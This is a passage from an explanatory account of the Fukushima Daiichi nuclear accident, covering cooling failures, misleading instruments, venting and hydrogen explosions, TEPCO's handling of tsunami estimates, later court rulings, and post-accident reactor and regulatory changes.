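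The flood then triggered the system's fail-safe logic. The condenser's pipes passed through the containment wall, so a broken pipe could have let radioactive steam escape. If battery-powered circuits detected a break, they signaled the valves on both sides of the wall to close. A circuit without power couldn't detect a break, so the designers made it send the same signal if it lost power.

The valves also needed power to move, alternating current for those inside the containment and battery power for those outside. A valve stayed where it was if its own motor lost power, so its final position depended on the order in which its power supplies failed as water spread through the building. On the loop the operators had been using, the valves outside the containment closed, including one on the steam supply pipe that had been open before the flood. In 2015 the IAEA reported that investigators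 still did not know the positions of the valves inside.

The condenser stopped cooling Unit 1 partly because the operators had just closed the return valve and couldn't reopen it without power. But even if the loop had been running when the flood came, the fail-safe logic would have stopped it by closing the steam supply. TEPCO later found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the condenser, so the logic had isolated an intact cooling system while the reactor still needed cooling.

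The flood also turned off the lamps that showed the valve positions. Managers directed the response from an emergency centre on higher ground, where, according to the IAEA, staff believed the condenser was still running. The agency concluded that this belief delayed attempts to restore cooling.

There were early signs that the condenser had stopped. At 16:42 a water-level gauge briefly came back and showed the water 2.5 metres above the top of the fuel. Fourteen minutes later the water was less than 1.9 metres above it. A working condenser returns its water to the reactor, so such a rapid fall suggested that this one wasn't working. At 17:15 the centre's engineers estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel within an hour.

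At 18:18 some valve lamps came back on and showed the valves were closed. The operators opened the two outside the containment and hoped the inner ones were open. They saw a little steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They were worried about the condition of the system, so they closed the return valve again at 18:25. They did not tell the emergency centre.

At 20:07 an operator read a pressure of about 70 bar from a gauge inside the reactor building (1 bar is roughly normal air pressure). This was close to the normal operating pressure, further evidence that the condenser had stopped. The operators tried the condenser again at 21:30, and it produced the same brief puff of steam. When staff could read the tank levels again in April, this loop's tank was 63% full, compared with about 80% before the accident, so the loop had used little of its water.

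A team in the reactor building told the control room that Unit 1's condenser was not working, and the control room told the emergency centre. But at 03:06 on 12 March, when TEPCO and the government announced plans to release steam from the containments, the TEPCO managing director still believed the condenser was running, so he expected Unit 2 to have priority.

### Water levels that read too high

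Faulty water-level readings added to the confusion. The gauge compared the pressure under a reference column, a pipe that was supposed to stay full of water, with the pressure under the water in the reactor. If the full column has height H and the water in the reactor has height h, the pressure difference is:

Δp = ρg(H − h)

Here ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The gauge calculated h from the pressure difference. But in a hot containment, water in the reference column can boil away. If the column loses x metres of water, the difference shrinks to ρg(H − x − h), and the gauge shows h + x, which is x metres too high.

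At 21:19 on 11 March, operators at Unit 1 connected temporary batteries to a gauge, which showed water 20 centimetres above the fuel. Within about half an hour, a worker entering the reactor building received 0.8 millisieverts of radiation in ten seconds, a sign that the fuel might already be damaged. At 02:30 the next morning, two gauges showed 1.3 metres and 0.5 metres of water above the fuel. The disagreement was reason enough to distrust them. TEPCO later concluded that boiling in the reference columns had probably caused the false readings. These readings made the reactor look safer than it was, whereas with an unpowered gauge the operators at least knew they lacked information.

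### Units 2 and 3: steam-driven pumps

In Units 2 and 3, a small turbine powered by the reactor's own steam drove a pump that forced water into the reactor. It could work without alternating current, but the operators needed battery power to control it. The designers intended it to run for at least four hours.

In Unit 2 the steam-driven pump ran for nearly three days, most of that time without any control. The IAEA's tentative explanation is that, with nobody regulating the pump, the water in the reactor rose until some of it spilled into the steam pipe and entered the turbine. This would have slowed the turbine and reduced the flow, so the water level regulated itself. The exhaust steam went into the suppression pool, a ring-shaped tank of water in the lower part of the containment. Seawater had flooded the room around this tank and probably carried away some of its heat, so the flood that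 disabled the controls may also have prolonged the cooling.

The operators did not know that Unit 2's cooling pump was working. At 21:01 on 11 March the emergency centre warned the government that the unit's fuel could be uncovered by about 21:40, and at 21:23 the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. At 02:55 the next morning, workers who had reached the pump room confirmed that the pump was running. For much of that night, some managers also wrongly believed that Unit 1 was being cooled.

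Unit 3's batteries had survived, so its operators could read their instruments and control the steam-driven pump. The pump stopped unexpectedly at 11:36 on 12 March, after about 20 hours. A larger steam-driven pump started automatically an hour later and ran for 14 hours. By then the reactor's pressure was low, and the operators feared that the larger pump's turbine would break and release radioactive steam outside the containment. They turned the pump off at 02:42 on 13 March and planned to use a diesel fire pump instead.

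The fire pump could inject water only at pressures below about 8 bar. To keep the reactor below that, the operators needed to open its relief valves, which release steam into the suppression pool. The valves would not open, because they needed battery power and compressed gas. The pressure reached 40 bar within an hour and more than 70 within two. The operators couldn't restart either steam-driven pump, because the batteries had run down. Switching pumps was reasonable if the relief valves worked, but the operators stopped the old pump before they could confirm that the new one was usable.

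Keeping the relief valves closed when the power failed was also a design compromise. If they had opened automatically, they would have released the steam that the turbine-driven pumps needed, and the reactor would have lost water before any low-pressure pump was ready. Keeping them closed helped during the first hours but was harmful later, when fire engines were the only remaining source of water.

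Workers collected batteries from cars to open the valves. At 09:08 on 13 March the pressure in Unit 3 fell, though TEPCO later attributed this to the automatic depressurisation system. Fire engines began injecting water at 09:25. In Unit 2 the pump failed at about 13:00 on 14 March, and the operators eventually used portable batteries to open the valves. The waiting fire engines then ran out of fuel, which further delayed the water injection.

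| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core cooling stopped | About 15:35 on 11 March | About 13:00 on 14 March | 02:42 on 13 March |
| Fire engines began injecting water | About 04:00 on 12 March | Shortly before 20:00 on 14 March | 09:25 on 13 March |
| Time without cooling | More than 12 hours | About 7 hours | Nearly 7 hours |
| Containment first vented | About 14:00 on 12 March | Never successfully | About 09:20 on 13 March |
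| Explosion in the reactor building | 15:36 on 12 March | None from hydrogen | 11:01 on 14 March |

Fuel melted in all three reactors. The fire engines arrived too late to prevent this, and some of their water never reached the fuel. TEPCO found that an unknown amount had flowed away through pipe branches leading to other equipment.

### Venting the containments

Steam and other gases from the damaged reactors raised the pressure in the containments. By 02:30 on 12 March, Unit 1's containment was at 8.4 bar, above its design pressure of about 5.3 bar. High containment pressure also hindered cooling. The fire engines could not pump water into a reactor at high pressure, and the reactor's pressure could not fall below the containment's because steam flows out of the reactor only while the containment is at a lower pressure.

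In the 1990s, TEPCO had installed pipes to vent gas from the containments through tall stacks. Each pipe had a metal disc that would burst only above a set pressure. Japanese policy was to delay venting until it was unavoidable, because venting would release radioactive material. The valves on the pipes needed electricity and compressed air, and without these, staff had to go into the reactor building to open the valves.

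The site superintendent ordered preparations to vent Unit 1 at 00:06 on 12 March. The emergency centre estimated that radiation where the teams would work was about 300 millisieverts an hour, so each person could stay for at most 17 minutes under the emergency limit of 100 millisieverts. TEPCO had also agreed with the local authorities to confirm the evacuation of a nearby town before venting. The first team set out at 09:04, after that confirmation.

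The first team's two workers opened one valve a quarter of the way by hand, and each received about 25 millisieverts. The second team turned back because the radiation near its valve was too strong. Other workers used a portable air compressor to open a larger valve from outside at about 14:00, and the containment pressure began to fall. The whole operation had taken more than 14 hours. The IAEA attributed this to high radiation and the lack of compressed air, but waiting for the evacuation also added to the delay.

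In Unit 3 the disc burst on the morning of 13 March and the containment vented, but a valve closed again for lack of air. Workers needed six and a half hours to reopen it. In Unit 2 the superintendent had the vent path opened in advance, while workers could still enter the building safely, but the pressure was still too low to burst the disc. When the pressure later rose, staff couldn't vent because the Unit 2 valve had closed again.

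Venting and emergency water injection belonged to level 4 of the plant's defences, but like the level 3 safety systems, they needed batteries, compressed gas and working instruments. The IAEA concluded that the tsunami was a common cause of failure across levels 1 to 3 and that the level 4 measures were inadequate.

### Hydrogen explosions

The metal tubes around the fuel contained zirconium, which reacts with steam at high temperature and produces hydrogen. The designers had planned for hydrogen inside the containments and filled them with nitrogen so that the hydrogen could not burn. This prevented explosions there. But as the containments overheated, hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, which contained ordinary air and had no equipment for removing hydrogen because the designers had not expected such a leak.

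Workers finished connecting the mobile power supply and a hose line for seawater at 15:30 on 12 March. Six minutes later, the explosion in Unit 1's building damaged both before anyone could use them. Radioactive rubble raised dose rates around the site, and the emergency centre temporarily withdrew workers from the area around Units 1 to 4. Seawater did not reach Unit 1 until 19:04, about four hours after the fresh water had run out.

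The next explosion, at Unit 3 on 14 March, interrupted work on three reactors. It injured workers and damaged the fire engines and hoses that supplied seawater to Units 1 and 3. Both units had been drawing from a single pit of seawater left by the tsunami. Earlier that day the pit had run low, and the staff had reserved what remained for Unit 3. They had just refilled the pit when the explosion came, and Unit 1 went without water for almost 19 hours. The explosion also affected the vent line at Unit 2, and workers later found its valve closed.

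Early on 15 March an explosion damaged Unit 4, although its reactor contained no fuel. Hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed into the building through the two units' shared exhaust pipes, which had no dampers to stop it flowing backwards. The operators had no working instruments in Unit 4's fuel pool, so they feared that the stored fuel had overheated. Crews spent days adding water to the pools at Units 3 and 4, and helicopters dropped about 30 tonnes of seawater on Unit 3. Inspections later showed that the fuel in both pools had stayed underwater.

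The explosion at Unit 1 happened to help Unit 2 by opening a panel in the wall of its building. Hydrogen probably escaped through the opening instead of accumulating, but radioactive gas could escape through it too. On the morning of 15 March, after a loud noise and a drop in a pressure reading at Unit 2, the superintendent told everyone not needed for monitoring or emergency work to go somewhere safe from radiation. About 650 people took this as an order to leave the site and went to another TEPCO plant nearby, while 50 to 70 stayed.

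TEPCO had planned for accidents that affected one unit at a time, as nuclear companies elsewhere usually did. If a unit lost power, it could draw some from a neighbouring unit through a connecting cable, but only if the neighbouring unit still had electricity.

### The generator that saved Units 5 and 6

Generator 6B could supply Unit 5 but not Units 1 to 4, because the plant's connecting cables linked the units only in pairs. Workers completed the connection to Unit 5 on the morning of 12 March, more than 16 hours after the flood.

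The operators still had trouble getting water into Unit 5. The reactor had been undergoing a pressure test, for which staff had disabled the controls that opened most of its relief valves. Its pressure rose as the fuel heated the water. The operators opened a small valve on top of the reactor vessel, but this did not lower the pressure enough, so they opened a relief valve whose controls still worked. Water began to enter the reactor at 05:30 on 14 March.

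The staff then installed temporary submersible pumps to carry heat to the sea. On 18 March they restarted a seawater pump that the flood had stopped, without having to repair it. This let them run one of Unit 6's water-cooled generators again the next day. Both reactors were below 100°C by the evening of 20 March.

According to the IAEA, Units 5 and 6 avoided fuel damage largely because generator 6B survived. Its air cooling and location protected the generator, and its switchboards did not flood. Generators 2B and 4B were also air-cooled and protected by their location, but their switchboards flooded.

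Units 5 and 6 were easier to save than Units 1 to 3 because they had been shut down for some time and produced much less decay heat. Unit 5 received no water for more than 60 hours after the flood. A reactor that had just been running at full power would have overheated in that time without some other cooling. One generator was enough partly because the lower heat gave the staff time to connect it.

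### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini is a better test of how much a remaining power source could help a plant with hot reactors. This TEPCO plant, about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, had four reactors, all running when the earthquake struck. The tsunami flooded equipment near the shore and left three reactors unable to transfer heat to the sea. But one grid line kept working, so the control rooms still had lights and working instruments. The operators could monitor the reactors, lower their pressure and use electric pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

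This gave the staff time to repair the seawater cooling. They brought in replacement motors and laid about 9 kilometres of temporary cable from parts of the plant that still had electricity to the pumps that had lost it. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March, with no melted fuel.

The workers at Daiichi improvised too. They powered gauges with temporary batteries, used fire engines as reactor pumps and laid cable to Unit 1 within a day. But they had to work without reliable instruments, while radiation and explosions kept driving them away. At Daini the operators could see what each reactor needed and keep it covered with water while others repaired the pumps. The workers there had to replace only one missing part of a cooling system that otherwise still worked.

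Some equipment also survived at Daiichi's damaged units, including two generators, a transformer and many of the seawater pumps. But the generators had no working switchboards, the transformer had no power source until a truck arrived, and the pumps had flooded motors, so none of them could restore cooling alone. A count of surviving equipment would therefore have been a poor guide to how close the plant was to recovery.

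Daini's success does not prove that the same effort would have saved Daiichi. The flood around Daini's main buildings was less severe, and its staff did not have to repair a plant that had lost almost every source of power at once. Their skill mattered a great deal, but they could use it because one grid line had, by luck, survived the earthquake.

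## Tsunami estimates at Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high. The company had built no protection against a wave of that size before March 2011, when the flood reached 15.5 metres and disabled the plant.

### Low ground and a short record

The Fukushima Daiichi site was originally a bluff 30 to 35 metres high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock and put Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. These heights are measured from a local reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level. The lower ground gave the reactors a firm rock foundation and made it easier to land heavy parts from ships. It also reduced the cost of pumping cooling water up from the sea, which the IAEA thought was the main reason for lowering the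 site.

Fukushima Daiichi was designed to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The figure came from a tide gauge at a port 50 kilometres to the south, which had recorded the tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Engineers in many countries relied on historical records at the time, but they usually added a margin by assuming an earthquake somewhat larger than any on record and as close to the site as possible. TEPCO did not assume a larger or closer earthquake.

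The earthquake records for the site went back only to 1611 and included no very large earthquake in the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. Planners took this as a reason not to expect one. But 400 years is a short time to judge events that might happen once in thousands of years, and the same Pacific belt had produced earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska in the 1960s.

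### Two documents from 2002

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunamis at nuclear plants, in which operators simulated many earthquakes from a fixed list of source areas and took the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got 5.7 metres, nearly twice the design figure. This was well below the reactor buildings but above the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres. TEPCO raised the pump motors, but the IAEA received no details showing that this would also have protected the pumps' wiring and instruments.

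The society based its list of source areas on past tsunamis, so the list included none in the trench off Fukushima. The IAEA later found that the method itself gave cautious results if the user assumed an earthquake there.

The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion did so in a forecast published the same year. It counted three large tsunami-producing earthquakes near the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years. It saw no good reason to expect the next one in the same places, so it treated the whole length of the trench, from northern Honshu to the latitude of Tokyo, as a possible source. If such earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is:

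P = 1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

A single rupture would cover about 200 kilometres, roughly a quarter of that length. An earthquake of this kind could therefore be expected on any one stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, about every 530 years, a chance of about 6% in 30 years.

### The 2008 calculation

The forecast did not specify how the sea floor would move, so in 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a model of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake that had struck more than 100 kilometres further north in 1896. They moved the modelled earthquake to the trench off Fukushima and ran the standard method again. They also tried a model of the Jogan earthquake of 869, which researchers had based on sand that the tsunami left inland.

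| Year | Basis | Tsunami height | Compared with the ground at Units 1 to 4 (10 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chile tsunami | 3.1 m | 6.9 m below |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m | 4.3 m below |
| 2008 | Government forecast, in front of Units 1 to 4 | 8.4 to 9.3 m | 0.7 to 1.6 m below |
| 2008 | Government forecast, southern end of the site | 15.7 m | 5.7 m above |
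| 2008–2009 | Model of the Jogan earthquake, in front of Units 1 to 4 | 8.7 m | 1.3 m below |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | 3.9 m below |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami, at the shore | 13.1 m | 3.1 m above |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami, highest flooding on the site | 15.5 m | 5.5 m above |

The ground also sank by about 0.7 metres during the 2011 earthquake, so the water was deeper around the buildings than the table suggests.

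The match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly a coincidence. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured a much larger area than TEPCO had modelled. According to the company's later studies, the earthquake produced several sets of waves that reached Daiichi almost together. They did not coincide at Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami was only 9.1 metres high at the shore.

In the 2008 calculation, an earthquake of a size that Japan had already experienced was enough to flood the site if it happened further south. Defenders of TEPCO often point out that most Japanese scientists had thought a magnitude 9 earthquake impossible in this trench, but the calculation did not assume one.

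### Why TEPCO waited

TEPCO's tsunami staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, in the summer of 2008. According to the government's investigation committee, the staff estimated that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. Muto decided to have the civil engineers' society examine the forecast first. Masao Yoshida, later the plant's superintendent during the accident, headed the department responsible and took part in the discussions. The committee found that the managers didn't believe such a wave would come.

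The power companies made their request to the society in 2009, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on protection against tsunamis. Neither the society nor the working group had finished by March 2011.

TEPCO told the IAEA that it had several reasons for waiting. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method was the accepted standard, and other companies used it. A disaster council in the prime minister's Cabinet Office had considered the forecast and decided not to plan for such an earthquake there. The Jogan tsunami needed more research, and TEPCO's boreholes had found deposits from it north of the plant but not south. The earthquake headquarters had given the location and probability in its forecast a low reliability grade.

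These were fair grounds for doubting the 15.7-metre figure, but they did not make the risk small enough to ignore. In 2006 a committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, had proposed that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The commission received this proposal but never endorsed it (Juraku and Sugawara, 2021, *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies*). If an earthquake flooded the site and melted the fuel once every 530 years, core damage would be about 19 times as frequent as the proposed limit. Even if a manager gave the forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the estimated risk would still be nearly twice the limit. These calculations assume that most such earthquakes would flood the plant, though some might not.

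TEPCO also had a much lower estimate from 2006, when its engineers tried out a new probabilistic method and estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at Daiichi only once in 100,000 to a million years. The company did not regard this as a true frequency. The government forecast was roughly 200 to 2,000 times higher, a difference that mainly shows how uncertain the risk was.

The IAEA mainly criticized TEPCO for taking no interim measures while it studied the tsunami estimates. A seawall would have been expensive and slow to build, but the company could have fitted watertight doors to the rooms that held switchboards and batteries, or kept spare batteries and mobile generators on the high ground behind the reactors. Such measures make more sense for floods than for many other hazards, because flood damage rises abruptly once water gets into a building. The shaking in 2011 exceeded even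 the revised design values at three of Daiichi's units without seriously damaging safety equipment, but the plant had no comparable margin against flooding.

Another company had already acted on an estimate from outside the standard method. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a scenario in which a tsunami would reach 5.7 metres at the Tokai Daini plant, compared with 4.9 metres under the standard method. The plant's owner raised the wall around its seawater pumps without waiting for the engineers' society to settle the science. This change was far smaller and cheaper than anything Daiichi needed. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres at Tokai Daini.

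TEPCO did not include cost or fear of admitting past error among the reasons it gave the IAEA. The evidence for cost comes from the committee's account of the 2008 discussions, and the evidence for fear comes largely from TEPCO itself. In 2012, its internal reform group wrote that staff had feared that adding measures against severe accidents might suggest to local residents and courts that the existing plants were unsafe, and that the company might have to shut them down. This admission concerned severe accidents in general, not the tsunami decision in particular, and TEPCO made it when it needed to show that it had changed. The admission still fits the company's behaviour better than scientific doubt alone, because TEPCO could have taken inexpensive precautions even while it doubted the forecast.

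### The regulator and the blackout assumption

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plants, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA never asked TEPCO to recalculate the tsunami risk. TEPCO's 2002 estimate was almost double the previous one. NISA knew of the new estimate but did not review it, because TEPCO did not formally submit it. In 2011, Fukushima Daiichi's licence still gave the design tsunami height as 3.1 metres.

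In 2006 NISA asked all operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which mentioned tsunamis only in general terms. By the end of 2010 TEPCO had submitted its reports on Units 3, 4 and 5. The reports did not include the tsunami evaluation, which was due by 2016. TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7-metre calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The inquiries explained this weakness differently. The IAEA emphasised the legal framework. Japanese law did not require operators to reassess their sites periodically, and according to Japanese reports NISA had no authority to impose new requirements on an existing plant. The IAEA also thought that an international review team would have recommended better methods, though Japan had not asked for one. (The IAEA organises such reviews, so it has an interest in recommending them.)

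NAIIC, the independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, was harsher. It called the accident man-made and said the industry had captured its regulators. It found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also criticised the civil engineers' tsunami committee because many of its members came from power companies. If that criticism is right, TEPCO had sent its uncomfortable result to a body that its own industry strongly influenced.

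Gaps in the law do not easily explain NAIIC's evidence about 2006. A regulator without the power to order changes could still have asked questions or published what it knew. But better laws would also have mattered, since even a determined regulator needed a way to make TEPCO act.

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission also assumed that a long station blackout would not happen. Its 1990 design guide instructed designers to plan for a short blackout, in practice about 30 minutes, but not a long one, because workers could be expected to restore the power lines or repair the emergency generators. The record seemed to support this assumption, since Japan's grid was very reliable and its generators rarely failed to start.

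That record came from isolated failures, so it gave no information about an event that disabled everything at once and blocked the roads repair crews would use. The guide therefore assumed that repairs, like equipment failures, would be independent of one another. Since 1988, the United States had required plants to show that they could survive a blackout, typically for four or eight hours, but even eight hours would not have been long enough at Daiichi.

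One of the commission's working groups studied station blackouts in the early 1990s but left the rule in the guide unchanged. Documents that emerged in 2012 showed that the group had asked power companies to write the reasons for not changing it.

### Uncomfortable knowledge

Juraku and Sugawara explained this kind of inaction with the social scientist Steve Rayner's idea of uncomfortable knowledge, which is information that endangers an institution. They argued that Japan's nuclear institutions often listed such information as a topic for future work and then failed to do the work.

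Some Japanese experts had recognised long before 2011 that earthquakes, floods and other external events might be the largest risks to the country's reactors. In the 1990s the first round of risk studies covered only failures that started inside a plant. Several regulatory experts accepted this because they expected the second round, ten years later, to include external events. But when the government made periodic safety reviews compulsory in 2002, it left risk studies out of them. External events other than earthquakes received few resources.

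Juraku and Sugawara thought the results of a fuller study were unwelcome because the industry and its supporters had told the public that Japanese plants were absolutely safe. Supporters could cite calculated accident rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the proposed safety limits, but those rates left out external events. One expert acknowledged this but said, without clear evidence, that the margin was large enough to cover such events. A study that included floods might have shown that a plant exceeded the limits, and the public case for its safety would then have collapsed.

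After an earthquake damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, officials discussed emergency plans for a nuclear accident triggered by a natural disaster. They dropped the idea because they feared it might cause unrest and misunderstanding among residents.

Juraku and Sugawara did not examine the 2008 tsunami calculation, but TEPCO's response fits their pattern in some ways, since it recorded the problem, sent it for further study and kept operating. However, their account depends on inferring motives from delays, which can also come from limited budgets or honest disagreement. They blamed incentives rather than a few bad actors. In their view, these incentives affected companies, regulators and experts, who all wanted definite answers about safety. If they are right, replacing the people in charge would not be enough to prevent another such delay.

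### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Daiichi, was closer to the source of the 2011 earthquake. The tsunami there reached 13.8 metres, slightly higher than at Daiichi's shore. Onagawa's main buildings stood on ground 14.8 metres high, and all three of its reactors shut down safely.

Tohoku Electric Power built Onagawa on much higher ground than its official design flood required, which was only 2 to 3 metres when the company applied to build Unit 1 in 1970. Accounts usually credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on the company's planning committee. He pointed to the Jogan tsunami of 869 and argued for ground of about 15 metres, while others thought 12 metres would be enough. Much of this story comes from colleagues' recollections after 2011, so his exact influence is uncertain. The 2011 tsunami would have flooded ground at 12 metres.

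Tohoku Electric also kept revising its estimate for Onagawa, calculating 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. The 2002 figure came from the same standard method that gave 5.7 metres at Daiichi. It was higher at Onagawa because the list of sources included large earthquakes nearby, and because the narrow bays of that coast funnel waves and make them higher. Tsunamis had reached 38 metres on the coast further north. Tohoku Electric therefore had local evidence of the danger, while TEPCO was building on a straight coast with a record of small waves.

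Onagawa's margin was very small. The wave slightly exceeded the 2002 estimate, and the ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake. Tohoku Electric estimated that the sea stopped about 80 centimetres below the lowered ground.

Onagawa's high ground kept the tsunami from reaching the main buildings over land, but seawater still flooded the basement of Unit 2's reactor building. It rose through an intake channel and an opening for a tide gauge, then ran in through a trench. The water submerged cooling pumps, and two of the unit's three emergency generators stopped. This did little harm because one of the plant's five outside power lines was still working.

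Tohoku Electric deserves credit for building Onagawa so far above its design flood level when the rules did not require it. That decision made the plant less dependent on luck, but the company could not have known that 14.8 metres would be just enough. Its methods could not rule out a wave one metre higher, which would have tested the plant's other defences. With only one such plant to study, it is also hard to separate the effects of the company's habits from those of the plant's location and the views of one influential engineer.

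### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade considering whether anyone should have foreseen the flood. The answer matters less for TEPCO's compensation payments, because Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for accident damage even if it was not at fault. Claims against the government or individual executives do require fault.

Lower courts disagreed about whether the government was liable. In March 2018 the Tokyo District Court held it liable together with TEPCO and said that better precautions could have prevented the disaster. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the government was not liable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered protection, TEPCO would have built a seawall designed for the tsunami calculated in 2008, and the real tsunami would have overcome it. The majority did not settle whether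 the tsunami was foreseeable.

The calculation gives this argument some support. It predicted the highest water at the southern end of the site and less than 10 metres in front of Units 1 to 4, where the sea came over in 2011. A wall designed for it might have been too low or in the wrong place. But the argument holds only if TEPCO would have built a seawall and taken no other measures. The dissenting judge thought the government should also have required watertight buildings. TEPCO had already made some buildings watertight at Fukushima Daini after the 2002 revision, although the tsunami flooded equipment near the shore there too.

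Other courts have followed the majority. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reported that the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2018 finding against the government. The judge said a seawall built to the estimate of the time would not have stopped the flooding. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits. In August, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the state, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). In September the Osaka District Court also cleared the government, according to Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). The court awarded some of the 221 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen from TEPCO; the plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion. On 16 October the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay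 in another case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

The cases against TEPCO's executives dealt more directly with whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen in a shareholder suit. The court found that the government's earthquake forecast was reliable enough to require action, and that watertight doors and rooms could probably have prevented the accident. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* summarises the High Court's judgment as finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

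Three former executives, including Muto, also faced criminal charges of negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and one other final in March 2025. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024. Prosecutors argued that TEPCO should have shut down the reactors until it had protected them, but the courts did not think the forecast was reliable enough to require that.

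These judgments are consistent with the IAEA's criticism of TEPCO. A criminal court had to decide whether the evidence in 2008 obliged particular people to shut down a power station. The IAEA applied a lower standard, expecting an operator with a credible warning to take some temporary precautions while checking whether the warning was right.

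## Changes to plants and emergency plans after the accidents

After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the RBMK reactor so that a rise in steam or an emergency shutdown would be less likely to cause a runaway reaction. No change to the control rods can stop decay heat, so after Fukushima Daiichi the operators of water-cooled reactors instead separated safeguards that a single flood could disable together, and bought pumps and generators to use if all the installed systems failed. Governments also revised their evacuation plans, partly because the Fukushima evacuation had killed patients.

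### The modified RBMK

| Feature | Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all the coolant | 4β to 5β | About β |
| Fixed absorbers in the core | Removed as the fuel burned (one left in Unit 4) | 80 to 90 added |
| Operating reactivity margin in steady running | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% |
| Water below the graphite of a withdrawn rod | 1.25 metres | None |
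| Time to insert the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, removing over 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest heat output for steady running | 200 megawatts tolerated | 700 megawatts |

Most of the earlier and later values appear in the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry summary of the design. The extra absorbers did most to reduce the steam effect. But they also absorb neutrons in normal operation, so the plants needed more enriched fuel. The operators therefore lost some of the fuel savings that had led them to remove the absorbers.

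Plants could lose that gain by running each load of the richer fuel for longer, which the IAEA warned against in 1992. Fuel that stays in the core longer ends up with less uranium-235 and more plutonium, which makes the steam effect stronger.

The new control rods have a longer absorbing section and leave no water at the bottom of the channel for the graphite to push out. The separate fast rods move through gas, with only a thin film of water cooling the channel walls, so water no longer slows them. In 1986, a scram from the minimum permitted margin removed far less reactivity in its first seconds than a loss of coolant could add, but in the modified reactor the fast rods remove more than twice as much as a loss of coolant adds.

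The evidence for these changes is stronger from reactor tests than from computer models. Engineers tested the fast rods on working reactors at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988, and the results matched the design. A Soviet working group, whose report the IAEA reprinted, put the modified reactor's properties into three models of the accident, and in all three the reactor shut down quickly enough. But none of the models had reproduced the speed of the real runaway, and for the original reactor they gave peak powers ranging from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level. The IAEA's safety group also attributed most of its information about the modifications to Soviet experts, which suggests it had not checked them itself.

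The Soviet programme also made the emergency protection harder to bypass by requiring two keys, and it added a control room display of the reactivity margin.

The modified RBMK still gains reactivity when it loses water, and it still has no Western-style containment building. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Seven RBMKs remain in operation, all in Russia, as Kraev reported in *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years* (2026). Russia extended Leningrad-4's licence to 2030, when the reactor will be about 50 years old. In *Russia*, the World Nuclear Association expects the remaining units to close by the mid-2030s.

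### Making one flood less likely to disable everything

In 2011 the European Union began a review of its nuclear plants, known as the stress tests. Operators had to work out how long the fuel would stay safe if an earthquake or flood exceeded the plant's design basis, or if the plant lost all power or all means of releasing heat. They also looked for "cliff edges", points at which a slightly worse event would cause a much worse outcome. At Fukushima Daiichi, one such point was a flood reaching the ground level of the turbine buildings.

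In October 2012, the European Commission reported the results of stress tests on 145 reactors. It found that 62 did not meet current standards for calculating flood risk, and 81 lacked protected storage for the equipment they would need in a severe accident. The tests could not force anyone to fix these weaknesses, because each country's own regulator decided what to require.

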